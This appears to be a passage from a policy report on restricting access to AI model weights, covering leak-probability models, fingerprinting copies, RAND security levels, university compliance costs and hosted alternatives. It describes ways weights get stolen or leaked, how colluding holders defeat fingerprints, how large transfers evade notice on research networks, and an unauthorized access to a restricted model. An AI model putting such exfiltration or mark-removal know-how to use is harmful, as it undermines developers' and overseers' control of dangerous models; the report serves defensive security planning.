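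Penalties for leaking model weights are also weaker. Researchers who unlawfully disclose official statistics risk prison because a statute protects the data. A model hub could enforce only its contract, unless the leak also broke an export or trade-secrets law. UK Biobank can threaten to cut off access to new records, which matters to a hospital that wants to keep publishing. The same threat from a hub would matter less, because someone who already has the weights needs nothing more from it until the next model comes out.

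### Checks that continue after approval

The most useful lesson for a hub is to keep checking researchers after approving them. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, uses the UK Biobank case to argue that oversight should continue for as long as researchers have the data, in addition to the initial review. The viewpoint also stresses that audit logs and secure platforms work only if an institution has to answer for what they reveal.

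Several of these checks would work for downloaded weights. Approval could expire after a year, as NIH's does, unless the holder reports on the work. Each institution on a UK Biobank project must confirm every year that everyone using the data is registered. UK Biobank also compares the authors of each paper with the researchers on the approved application and asks the institution about anyone missing. A hub could do the same with papers about a restricted model. This would catch honest laboratories that had let a new colleague use the weights without telling anyone, which may well be the most common breach.

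It would not have caught the people who exported the data in April, who were using other people's accounts and had no intention of publishing. Catching them requires monitoring what users do. UK Biobank's platform company checked for unusual downloads only after they had happened, and it missed these. If weights were on a university's own server, the hub couldn't do even that much monitoring itself and would depend on the university to keep and review logs.

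UK Biobank's rules for reopening also suggest a way to get old copies deleted. To regain access, researchers and their institutions must, among other duties, confirm that they have deleted the data from finished projects. By late October, Collins reported that most researchers had complied, although some remained locked out because they had not removed participants' data from private code repositories. A hub could similarly refuse a university any new restricted model until it had accounted for its old ones, which would give laboratories a reason to answer reminders that they now ignore. Signed statements of deletion can be false, though, so the Oversight Committee also wants UK Biobank to audit the highest-risk institutions.

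## How the chance of a leak grows with the number of holders

Annual renewals and audits may make each holder less likely to leak restricted weights, but every approval adds another place where a leak can start. Once one complete copy is public, the restriction ends, so a host needs to estimate the chance that at least one holder leaks.

### The basic formula

Suppose *n* holders have a copy, and let *p* be the chance that any one of them leaks it in a year. Assume that *p* is the same for everyone, stays constant, and doesn't depend on what other holders do. The chance that one holder gets through *t* years without a leak is (1 − *p*)^*t*, which is almost exactly e^(−*pt*) when *p* is small. All *n* holders must manage this, so their chances multiply to e^(−*npt*). The chance of at least one leak within *t* years is therefore

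1 − e^(−*npt*).

For illustration, the table assumes that *p* = 0.1%, or one leak a year for every thousand holders.

| Holders | Chance of a leak in one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 39% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | almost certain |

To keep the chance of a leak below 10%, *npt* has to stay below 0.105. At the assumed rate, that allows about 105 holders for one year, or 21 for five years. If vetting halved *p*, the host could approve twice as many people at the same risk.

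The number of holders will usually grow. If a hub approves 100 new holders a year and nobody deletes their copy, the chance of a leak within five years is 71%, compared with 39% for a fixed group of 100.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula still works when some holders are more careless than others, because only the sum of their rates matters. Suppose 95 of 100 holders have a rate of 0.05% a year and the other five have a rate of 1%. The chance of a leak in a year is 9.3%, about the same as before, but the five careless holders account for just over half of it. Refusing those five would cut the chance to 4.6%. The formula underestimates the chance of a leak if a host approves its strongest applicants first, because the average rate then rises as the programme grows.

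Sharing computers can lower the risk. Suppose 1,000 holders keep their copies on 100 university clusters, and the only danger is a break-in, with a 0.1% chance per cluster per year. The chance of a leak in a year is then 9.5%, compared with 63% if each holder used a separate machine with the same 0.1% risk. But a cluster with hundreds of accounts may well be ten times as likely to leak as one laboratory's machine, which would cancel the benefit.

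The hub is also a shared point of failure, as the July attack on Hugging Face's infrastructure showed (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). If the hub has a 1% chance a year of leaking the weights, the total chance of a leak with ten holders is 2.0%, and halving the number of holders only reduces it to 1.5%. Below a certain number of holders, a host reduces the risk more by securing its own servers than by refusing applicants.

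An institution with many users raises the risk sharply if the host counts it as one holder. If 100 universities each let 20 people open the file, and each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year is 86%.

A count of approved institutions can miss people who have access, as an incident in April 2026 showed. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model, which it considered useful to hackers, to 40 large companies. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (2026), members of a private online forum reached the model through a system meant for Anthropic's outside suppliers. One member had access and worked for a contractor, which a count of the 40 companies would have left out. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group got in on the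 day of the announcement. If each of 40 holders had a 0.1% chance of a leak a year, the chance of a leak on any given day would be about 1 in 9,000. The incident involved hosted access and there was no report that weights had escaped, so it isn't an estimate of *p* for downloads.

Theft breaks the assumption of independence because a thief can choose among holders. Suppose a capable group is willing to try every holder and has a 5% chance of getting into any one holder's computers. With 20 holders, it has a 64% chance of success, and with 100 holders, more than 99%. The formula's 9.5% for 100 holders covers scattered accidents and occasional bad faith, and could be far too low for a determined attacker. The number of holders doesn't affect the chance of theft from the developer.

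A model's fame also raises the leak rate. The people who gained access to Mythos reportedly built simple websites with it, which suggests that they mainly wanted to try a famous model. When *p* changes over time, the calculation adds up each year's rate instead of multiplying one rate by *t*. If *p* starts at 0.1% and doubles every year as a model becomes better known, 100 holders have a 50% chance of a leak within three years, compared with 26% at a constant rate. For a model like LLaMA, the rate may instead be highest in the first week. The rate should eventually fall once an equally capable public model exists, because people can download that model instead.

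### Grimes's model of how long secrets last

The best-known attempt to estimate a rate like *p* comes from work on conspiracy theories. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, wanted to test whether, for example, NASA could have faked the moon landings and kept it quiet. He assumed that any one participant could expose the secret, on purpose or by accident, and that outsiders would not discover it independently. His formula for the chance of exposure is

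1 − e^(−*tφ*), where *φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

and *N* is the number of people who know. For small groups this is nearly the same as the formula above, because *φ* is then close to *Np*. For large groups it gives lower odds. Grimes's *φ* is the chance of at least one leak in a year, so it can't exceed 1, and the chance of exposure within a year can't exceed 63%. For 10,000 holders at 0.1%, his formula gives 63% where the simple one gives over 99.9%. The simple formula seems better here, since a leak that is nearly certain within a year should have a probability near 100%.

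Grimes estimated *p* from three American scandals that insiders exposed. For each, he took the largest plausible number of people involved and the time until exposure, and assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then.

- The National Security Agency's PRISM programme of internet surveillance lasted about six years before the contractor Edward Snowden exposed it. Grimes counted all 30,000 of the agency's staff, which gives *p* = 0.0004% a year.
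- In the Tuskegee study, US health officials left men with syphilis untreated for 25 years after penicillin was known to cure it. With 6,700 people involved, the estimate is again about 0.0004%.
- FBI laboratory staff used unsound forensic methods for at least six years after a colleague began to complain. With 500 people, the estimate is 0.0245%, about 60 times higher.

Using the lowest of these, Grimes calculated that a faked moon landing involving NASA's 411,000 employees would have had a 95% chance of exposure within four years. A secret that needed constant upkeep could involve at most about 2,500 people and still have less than a 5% chance of exposure over five years.

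Critics found a mathematical mistake within days. On the journal's website, nmrqip (2016) pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that Grimes had used a constant-rate formula for groups that shrink as members die. Some of his curves therefore fell over time, which is impossible for the chance that a secret has already come out. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the changing rate, as in the fame example above. His main results stood because they assumed groups of constant size.

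The objections to his data are harder to answer. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, called the head counts guesswork because PRISM may have involved only hundreds of people, or even tens. With 300 people instead of 30,000, Grimes's method would give a rate 100 times higher, about 0.04%. Robbins also objected that three cases are too few and that all three secrets came out. Grimes had acknowledged that choosing exposed secrets might make his estimates too high, but thought his generous head counts more than offset this. The journal's handling editor, Chris Bauch, replied to the critics that three estimates were better than none.

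*Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) extends the model to groups that grow over time, keeping the lowest leak rate. On those assumptions, public health bodies alone would have had an even chance of hiding a COVID-19 hoax for 171 weeks. If the growing number of researchers also had to take part, the period would have fallen to 50 weeks.

Choosing the lowest *p* made sense for his argument, because if even very discreet conspirators would fail, real ones would too. The same choice would be reckless for a host. A host that accepts a 10% chance of a leak in a year could have about 25,800 holders under the lowest *p*, but only 430 under the FBI estimate.

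### What leak records say about the rate

Estimating *p* properly requires the number of holders, how long they held the material, and how many leaked it. The number of holders is missing for the known model leaks, so any estimate from them relies on a guess. The table below lists such guesses next to Grimes's estimates and two rates calculated from the UK Biobank figures given earlier.

| Evidence | Rate per person per year | Holders allowed at a 10% chance in one year |
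|---|---|---|
| PRISM, with 30,000 people | 0.0004% | 25,800 |
| UK Biobank data offered for sale: 3 listings, 28,582 researchers, about two years | 0.005% | 2,000 |
| FBI forensics, with 500 people | 0.0245% | 430 |
| The assumed value | 0.1% | 105 |
| UK Biobank data published by accident: 200 cases in a year, 28,582 researchers | 0.7% | 15 |
| LLaMA, if 1,000 people had the files when it leaked after a week | 5% | 2 |

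The rates differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and none of them measures exactly what a host wants to know. The figure of 200 accidental cases is a cautious reading of one expert's "hundreds", and some researchers may have been responsible for several. Researchers are also less likely to publish large model files by accident than the material in those cases. The sales figure covers only listings that somebody noticed. PRISM is the only case that concerns classified material, and an intelligence agency can screen and prosecute its staff in ways that a university can't. The LLaMA row depends entirely on the invented figure of 1,000.

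Even with an accurate head count, the time until a first leak gives only a rough estimate of the leak rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from about one-fortieth of the estimate to nearly four times it. If exactly 1,000 people had LLaMA, the plausible range would be roughly 0.13% to 19% per person per year.

Showing that the leak rate is low also takes many holder-years without a leak. If no leak occurs in *H* holder-years, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*H*. To show that *p* is below 0.1%, a host would need about 3,000 holder-years without a leak, for example 1,000 holders for three years, and would have to be sure that it would have heard of any leak. AlphaFold 3 may have enough holder-years by now, but outsiders can't check that or whether its host would have heard of a leak.

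A host that is uncertain about *p* can still plan by averaging the chance of a leak over several values of *p*. Suppose it considers 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% equally likely. With 100 holders, the average chance of a leak in a year is 18%, almost twice the chance if *p* is 0.1%, and most of it comes from the possibility that *p* is 1%. Keeping the average below 10% allows about 43 holders, compared with 105 if *p* is 0.1%. This favours starting with a few dozen holders and adding more only after some time without a leak. A period without a leak would be decent evidence that *p* isn't 1%, though only weak evidence that it is very low.

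### Giving each holder a different copy

A host can try to lower *p* by making leaks traceable, as Google DeepMind does with the identifier in each copy of AlphaFold 3. Researchers call this fingerprinting. Each holder gets a slightly different copy, so a leaked copy can be traced to its holder.

*Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "fingerprint" only for traits that a model already has, and calls deliberately added marks "watermarks". *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Vasilakos, 2026) compares how data changes as it passes through a model's layers, and reports that this shows which models are related even after fine-tuning, compression or merging. A hub could use such a method to recognise a modified copy of a restricted model, but not to tell which holder leaked it, because every holder's copy has the same traits.

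To add a mark, a developer usually trains the model to give an unexpected answer to a particular question. Anyone who knows the question can then test a suspect model by asking it. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) added 24,576 such marks to an 8-billion-weight Llama model without significantly reducing its performance, about 100 times more than earlier methods could add. In a test with 8,192 marks, over 60% survived when the researchers fine-tuned the model on new instructions. The owner needs only a few surviving marks to recognise a model, so this is a good result for cases of accidental loss.

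Marking each copy used to require a separate fine-tuning run, and a popular model could need thousands. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that turns a written description of a mark into the necessary weight changes in a single step. They tested it on models with up to 7 billion weights, much smaller than the ones a hub would most want to restrict.

### Whether the marks survive

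Whether a mark survives depends on whether people modify the model for ordinary reasons or to remove the mark. Newer marks hold up well under ordinary changes. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compared a new kind of mark with two older ones on three models of 1 to 8 billion weights. After fine-tuning on chat data, the new mark was always detectable. One older mark was detectable 40% of the time on one model and never on the other two, and the other older mark was never detectable. *EverTracer* (2025) reports a mark that also survived when researchers pruned the model or merged it with others, but its limitations section notes that deliberate attempts to erase such marks had not been studied systematically.

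Other researchers have since found that determined adversaries can defeat many marks. Nasery, Contente and colleagues completely bypassed ten recently proposed fingerprinting schemes while keeping the models useful (*Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, 2025). Marks that survive a hobbyist's fine-tuning may therefore not survive a careful leaker, the person a host would most like to identify.

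Holders who cooperate are a particular problem, because their copies differ only in the marks. *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a widespread weakness in marks for image generators, which is that people who pool their copies can produce a model whose mark doesn't reliably match any of theirs. It proposes a defence that would make the combined model work badly. *BlackCATT* (2026) found a similar pattern in federated learning, where several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Simple marks identified a single leaker about as well as a more elaborate scheme, but failed when participants colluded.

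Nasery, Hayase and colleagues designed their marks to identify holders who collude. They put each mark in about a quarter of the copies, chosen at random, so that any small group of holders would share some marks. In tests with 2,048 copies and three colluding holders, the owner almost always identified at least one of the three when it used more than 2,048 marks in total, or about 500 per copy. Their proof requires nearly 800 times as many marks for five colluders as for three. They think larger groups are unlikely, since answering each question with several models costs more. That is reasonable for a commercial service, but less so for an attacker who needs only a few answers. The researchers, some of whom work for the company Sentient, had not tested collusion combined with fine-tuning.

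### How much a mark would deter

Even a perfect mark deters only people who think about the consequences. Suppose 40% of leaks are deliberate and a mark deters half of those. The annual rate per holder then falls from 0.1% to 0.08%, and the chance of a leak in a year among 1,000 holders falls from 63% to 55%. If 90% of leaks were deliberate and a mark deterred four-fifths of them, the chance would fall to 24%. The value of fingerprinting therefore depends mostly on why holders leak, which is hard to tell from the known cases.

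A watermark apparently did not deter the employee who leaked Mistral's model miqu, though the employee may not have known the copy was marked. A host that wants to deter leaks should tell holders that their copies are marked but keep the details of the marking secret.

Carelessness is different because nobody decides to leak. In March 2026, Anthropic exposed nearly 3,000 internal documents because its content management system made uploaded files public by default, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). A holder could easily make the same mistake with a model file, and a mark would not have made anyone check the setting. A mark might still help indirectly, because a university's managers have a reason to check their settings if they know that the host can trace a leak to the university and suspend its access to other models.

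A mark that identifies the holder of each copy does little to deter a thief who steals one. The host would learn whose computers the thief had broken into, which would help fix the weakness, but it might also blame an honest victim. It would need other evidence, such as the holder's access logs, before treating a mark as proof of misconduct. If the thief keeps the model private, the host never gets a copy to test.

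Marks could also help reduce the uncertainty about *p*. Whenever a marked copy turned up in public, the host would learn what kind of holder it came from and how long that holder had kept it. After several leaks, the host could begin to estimate separate leak rates for groups such as large universities and small companies, and adjust its approval rules to match.

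## Whether university labs can keep model weights secure

A hidden mark in the weights may show which holder lost them, but only after the loss. Preventing theft depends on the holder's computers and staff. In a vetted-researcher tier, most holders would probably be university laboratories, whose security varies widely.

### Five levels of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024) sorted attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defined a security level (SL) for each group that would probably stop it. It based the levels partly on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. Each level includes every measure from the levels below it.

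| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where the weights are |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Hobbyists, and criminals who try the same trick on everyone | Mostly with an ordinary cloud provider |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Only on servers, never on laptops |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | In a few central stores that no user can read directly |
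| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | On physically separate machines, with hardware that limits outgoing data |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states prioritise | On a completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

RAND offers these as rough benchmarks, not a formal standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the attackers in the last row.

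In 2024, RAND judged that SL5, the highest of its five security levels, was not yet achievable. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) drafts requirements that would let leading AI companies reach it by 2028 or 2029. The requirements are designed to defend against an attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the five levels to research ideas, which are harder to guard than weights because people can pass some of them on in a short conversation.

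### What a secure holder would have to do

SL2 and SL3 are the levels that matter most for a university. The table gives some of RAND's measures for each.

| Control | SL2 | SL3 adds |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and devices | A physical security key for anyone who touches the weights | Machines used for nothing less secure, and a cap on the number of people with access |
| Storage | Strong encryption, with the keys in a separate management system | Copies only in a few centrally managed places |
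| Outgoing transfers | No unencrypted weights on public networks | Software that lets people use the weights but not copy them |
| Logging | Records that nobody can edit, and searches for stray copies | Automatic alerts for unusual activity, and spot checks by staff |
| Staff | Regular training and fake phishing emails | Background checks, and fresh screening every six months for people with access |
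| Incidents | A response team on call at all hours, and reports of severe breaches to the police and others affected | At least two dozen security staff, or 5% of the organisation if that is more |

RAND's threat model for SL2 leaves out insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at that level. A hub that wanted protection against an approved researcher's colleague would therefore need SL3. That requires two dozen security staff, more than any single laboratory could employ, so the university would have to provide the protection.

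Limits on outgoing transfers are the hardest control to apply to small models. RAND suggests letting approved researchers run any code on a secure server, provided each takes out no more than about 1 gigabyte (GB) a month. That is a thousandth of a 1,000 GB model, but the AlphaFold 3 weights take up only about 1 GB, so one researcher could remove all of them in the first month.

RAND also suggests limiting a model's total yearly output to less than 1% of the size of its weights. For AlphaFold 3, that would be 10 megabytes a year, or about 27 kilobytes a day, which is too little for most research. RAND acknowledges that such limits may stop working if much smaller models acquire dangerous abilities. Biological design tools are often small, so this problem would probably affect some of the first models in a vetted tier.

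### What universities already meet

The closest thing US universities have to a common security standard is NIST SP 800-171, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology wrote for contractors who handle sensitive but unclassified government information. Revision 2 contains 110 requirements in 14 groups, such as access control and incident response. Revision 3, from 2024, has 97 requirements in 17 groups.

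Since 25 January 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has applied this standard to the controlled-access genetic data described earlier. The rule covers approved users whether or not NIH funds them, according to the University of Maryland, Baltimore. Emory University says in *Securing NIH Controlled-Access Genomic Data* that it applies to new and renewed agreements. Because NIH approvals last a year, the rule should have reached nearly every active project by early 2026. COGR, an association of research universities, says in its *Summary of Recent Updates to the NIH Genomic Data Sharing Policy* (2025) that researchers must attest that their institution's systems comply.

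NIH was not legally required to apply 800-171 to genomic data. The University of Kentucky's *Genomic Data Management* notes that NIH does not class the data as Controlled Unclassified Information, the category the standard was written for, and uses the standard's requirements as good practice. A model hub could similarly write 800-171 into its agreements with holders of model weights without a new law.

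However, an attestation may not mean that every required protection is in place. CASC's *NIST SP 800-171* (2025), guidance from a coalition of university computing centres, says NIH currently accepts a security plan with dates for meeting any outstanding requirements. A laboratory can therefore hold the data while some protections are missing. That may be tolerable for genetic records, but a thief could copy an entire model through a single gap.

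A lab that fully complied with 800-171 would still fall short of SL3, because RAND lists the standard as one of about 40 measures at that level. The standard also protects information that people need to read, such as patient records. Most researchers who use a model never need to read its weights, so a holder can restrict access to them more tightly than the standard requires.

### Outside inspection, and its suspension

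The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is how the US Defense Department checks whether contractors, including universities, meet such standards. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *DFARS Changes to Integrate CMMC Requirements Effective November 10* (2025), universities should expect the requirements in contracts from that date. At Level 1, contractors assess themselves. Level 2 covers more sensitive information and the 800-171 requirements, and many contractors would have needed an outside assessor from November 2026.

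The department suspended that plan on 13 July 2026. *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review* (Wakeman, 2026) reported that the department would keep the self-assessments. MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* reported that on 3 September the department told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from existing contracts. The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said that "compliance doesn't equal security", because an assessment records a contractor's position on only one day. In late October, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the review's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes.

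EDUCAUSE (2026), an association for information technology in higher education, told the department that the paperwork diverts money from security and that assessors can interpret many requirements in very different ways. The complaint is fair and would apply to a hub too. But a hub that relied on self-assessment would have only its contract to discourage false claims, whereas CASC warns that a university that reports an inaccurate score to the department risks a lawsuit under the False Claims Act, a US law against defrauding the government.

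The evidence on readiness is thin and mostly concerns companies. Washington Technology's *CMMC enforcement begins with mixed industry readiness* (2025) reports a survey in which two-thirds of defence contractors had been preparing for years, yet nearly 40% had not finished their required self-assessments. For universities, Campus Technology's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2025) describes scattered IT management, laboratories that run their own systems, and central staff who can't see every device. Those weaknesses would matter at least as much for securing model weights.

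### Costs and time

Published costs vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

| What the figure covers | Smaller institution | Larger institution |
|---|---|---|
| IT, preparation and training, from a COGR survey of its members | $19,900 | $212,555 |
| Three-year self-assessment, federal estimate | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Three-year outside assessment, federal estimate | $104,670 | $117,768 |
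| Self-assessed compliance, Small Business Administration estimate for small defence contractors | $388,600 | – |
| Outside certification, from the same source | $593,800 | – |

CASC gives the figures in the first three rows, and the Defense Department cited those in the last two when it suspended outside assessments. The Small Business Administration's figures may be so much higher because they include the cost of meeting the requirements as well as checking them. CASC says its figures exclude new computing hardware, and that a fully isolated system could cost millions of dollars a year.

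A new system on campus takes at least a year to plan and build. Washington University in St. Louis told researchers in *Stay Informed & Inspired* that its computing service would need a year of changes to meet the NIH rule. Renting a secure cloud environment is quicker, but studies that CASC cites put cloud computing at three to eight times the cost of running comparable machines on campus. More than half of CASC members avoided both options by upgrading systems they had already built for medical records, and then attested to their own compliance. A university without such a system would wait much longer, perhaps longer than the restriction on the model would last.

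### AlphaFold 3 on university clusters

Universities already handle model weights that they may not share freely, such as those of AlphaFold 3. Boston University lets researchers run the model on its shared cluster, but each user must request, download and use a personal copy of the weights. The University of Hong Kong has the same rule. Monash University in Australia supplies Google DeepMind's software and reference databases but not the weights, so that each user has to understand the legal limits on using them.

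The rule helps to enforce the terms, because the identifier in a leaked copy would point to one person instead of a whole university. But it also multiplies the copies that need protecting. At HKU, users download the file elsewhere, upload it to their own folder on the cluster and decompress it there. The decompression command keeps the original by default, so a typical user could end up with three copies. Sixty users would then have 180, not counting backups.

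Part of the process also happens outside the university's control. Both universities tell users to give Google a Gmail address, though Boston's students can use their university accounts. A personal Gmail account may not have the security checks that the university applies to its own accounts.

On Google's request form, applicants state whether they intend to give other researchers in their organisation access, for instance on a central cluster. Boston and HKU tell users to answer "No". Since Google's terms allow sharing within an organisation, a computing centre could probably apply for one copy and answer "Yes". It could keep that copy where users can't read it, run predictions for them, and add people only after they have accepted the terms.

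According to the leak formula, replacing 60 personal copies with one central copy could be the better choice even if the central copy were many times more likely to leak than any one personal copy. But its identifier would not show which user was responsible for a leak, so the centre would need good logs.

### Three places to keep the weights

The table applies RAND's criteria to three common settings. The grades are judgements about a typical example of each, and a particular laboratory could do better or worse.

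| Setting | Likely security | Attackers it might stop | Access it could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab server run by students | SL1 at best | Amateurs | Public and click-through models, and identity-verified access to low-risk ones |
| Campus cluster | SL1 and parts of SL2 | Amateurs and some opportunistic professionals | Identity-verified access, and vetted access to medium-risk models |
| Accredited secure enclave, a separate system for sensitive work | SL2 and parts of SL3 | Most opportunistic professionals, and some insiders and organised criminals | Vetted access to high-risk models, after adding limits on copying |

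A lab server run by students may fall short of even SL1, which requires individual accounts, multifactor login and software updates within about a month. A doctoral student looking after the server between experiments may meet these requirements for a while, but when the student graduates, old accounts often stay open and there may be nobody left who knows the passwords. Attackers can also get in through a personal laptop that connects to the server. RAND recounts that the breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, although the software's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier.

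Professional staff run a campus cluster, install updates and keep logs, but hundreds of people run their own programs on the same machines. SL2 prohibits copying the weights to an ordinary file in an ordinary folder, which is how Boston and HKU store AlphaFold 3. A user who sets the wrong permissions on a folder could expose the file to everyone on the system. *Evolving HPC services to enable ML workloads on HPE Cray EX* (2025), a paper from Switzerland's national supercomputing centre, says shared systems have no "silver bullet" for security and depend on continuous monitoring and prompt responses.

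Large transfers are also less conspicuous at a university than RAND assumes. Its analysis treats the size of frontier models as a security advantage because moving terabytes out of a company attracts attention. But research networks are built to move large datasets, and a 10-gigabit connection could carry all 350 GB of OPT-175B out of a cluster in about five minutes. Unless staff monitor the weights specifically, the transfer could look like an astronomer sending telescope data to a colleague.

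An accredited enclave has its own accounts, machines and rules for taking data out, and an outside assessor has checked them. EDUCAUSE's *Navigating CMMC Level 2 Certification in Higher Education* (2026) describes how the University of California San Diego obtained CMMC Level 2 certification, which shows that universities can build one. An enclave for weights would still need the SL3 measures that NIST SP 800-171 leaves out, above all a way for researchers to use the weight file without being able to read it. Otherwise, an approved researcher could leak the model from inside the enclave.

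None of the three settings would withstand a determined intelligence agency. SL4 requires guards on every route to the machines, a ban on phones nearby and four independent layers of protection. A university that did all this would be running something close to a military facility.

A model's effective security level, like its effective tier, is the lowest among all the places that hold a copy, including the developer. If a host approves 20 well-secured enclaves and one student-run server, the model is protected only against amateurs. The host should therefore set one minimum security level for each model and apply it to every holder, regardless of the professor's reputation.

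The minimum security required of a laboratory need not exceed the developer's own, at least against outside thieves, who could steal the weights from the developer instead. Some developers' security may be weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some developers have made no public commitments about securing weights, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still keep weights on their laptops. The report also lists no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, so it must not be counting the theft of NovelAI's weights. But each additional holder adds insiders who could steal the weights and chances for an accidental leak, so a developer's weak security is not a good reason to approve laboratories with weak security.

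### Whether only rich universities could take part

One objection to requiring an enclave for high-risk models is that only wealthy institutions could study them. This would exclude many of the independent and overseas researchers whom identity and funding checks already disadvantage. Safety would also suffer if the only outside experts able to examine a dangerous model worked at a dozen universities with close ties to its developer.

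Sharing enclaves would remove much of this cost. CASC reports that some universities already subscribe to another institution's protected system. Terra, a cloud platform for biomedical research, claims its users already comply with the NIH rule. Emory says researchers should be able to include the cost of a secure environment in their NIH grant budgets.

If a shared enclave cost $3 million a year, for example, one laboratory could not afford it alone, but 60 laboratories would pay $50,000 each. There would be one copy of the weights to protect instead of as many as 60. A shared enclave could also help researchers who can't afford the hardware to run a large model. For a small department, the cost of that hardware may be a bigger obstacle than the security rules.

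This reply is convincing for most uses of a model, but many laboratories still can't afford $50,000 and would need a subsidy. An enclave in the United States would also have to refuse people excluded by export controls or sanctions. As more laboratories rely on one enclave, it becomes a more attractive target for theft, and more work stops if it has to close, as happened to UK Biobank's users.

Research on a model's internal workings is harder to accommodate. RAND says that popular software for this work fails SL3 because it gives researchers full access to the weights. One of RAND's alternatives is a room with no network connection, where approved people can run whatever they like but can't bring storage devices in or out. This works for small models as well as large ones because it doesn't depend on file size. But RAND would limit such access to 50 people, and a researcher in Nairobi would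 have to travel to the room.

The other alternative is to build approved tools that let researchers answer particular questions about the model without seeing the weights. An enclave that did this would in effect be a hosted platform run by a university, and its users would not need to be holders of the weights.

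## Letting researchers use a model without downloading it

Whether researchers can work on a host's copy of a model, instead of holding their own, depends on what their research involves.

### What researchers use the weights for

In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied how researchers use open-weight language models. They chose eight model families, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and searched for papers that named one in the title or abstract. For each family they reviewed up to 100 of the most cited papers, about 550 in all. They excluded papers that only mentioned a model or only sent it prompts, which left 258, published between 2019 and 2024, whose methods needed the weights.

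For comparison, a review of about 200 papers that mentioned closed models found 129 that used GPT-4 or Claude 3, all by prompting. A separate search found eight papers that fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI's interface.

The first three columns of the table come from the study, and the last is a judgement about each use.

| Use | Share of the 258 papers | OpenAI's interface in June 2025 | Could it run on a host's computers? |
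|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% | Limited | Yes |
| Examining the model's internals | 27% | Training statistics only | Yes, if the host provides internal readings |
| Compression | 27% | No | Mostly |
| Other modifications | 16% | No | Yes, if researchers can run their own code |
| Continued pretraining on large amounts of text | 8% | No | Yes, at a high computing cost |
| Combining models | 8% | No | Yes, if the host accepts the other model |
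| Testing hardware | 1% | No | Only on the host's hardware |

The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers fall under several uses. They cover only papers selected for needing the weights, so they don't show that two-thirds of AI research involves fine-tuning. Most of the papers are in computer science, and none of the open models is newer than April 2024.

Miller and colleagues counted a paper as needing the weights if its authors could not have done the work through a website or a commercial interface. Some work that meets this condition can still be done without downloading the model. Of the 174 papers that fine-tuned a model, 149 trained it on new data, and that training could run as well on a host's machines as on a university's. Hardware tests are the clearest exception, because testing how well a model runs on a particular phone requires putting it on the phone. Researchers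 could compress a model on a host's machines, but to test it on their own devices they would have to download the compressed copy, which may be nearly as dangerous as the original.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that open weights are enough for evaluating and comparing models, and for much of the research on their internals. Researchers studying how training data shaped a model's behaviour often also need the data itself or versions of the model saved during training. A host that provided these on its own platform could support research that downloading the weights would not.

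### An interface with extra permissions

The simplest substitute for a download is a hosted model that accepts more than prompts. To fine-tune one, a researcher uploads a file of examples and chooses some settings. The provider trains a private version on its own machines, keeps the new weights, and lets the researcher prompt that version. In June 2025 OpenAI accepted up to 512 megabytes of examples and offered three training methods with a few adjustable settings. Most of the fine-tuning papers in CSET's sample used techniques or amounts of data that this interface did not allow.

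The gap has since widened. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model through its self-service platform could no longer start after 7 May 2026, and active customers will be unable to train new versions from 6 January 2027.

People who evaluate models for dangerous abilities want much deeper access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes a level at which evaluators can see:

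- the scores that the model gives to each possible next word;
- its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers;
- its gradients, which show how a small change to each weight would affect the result.

They can also fine-tune the model towards a goal they define. According to the paper, this level carries the greatest security risk, because evaluators could use the readings to reconstruct parts of the model.

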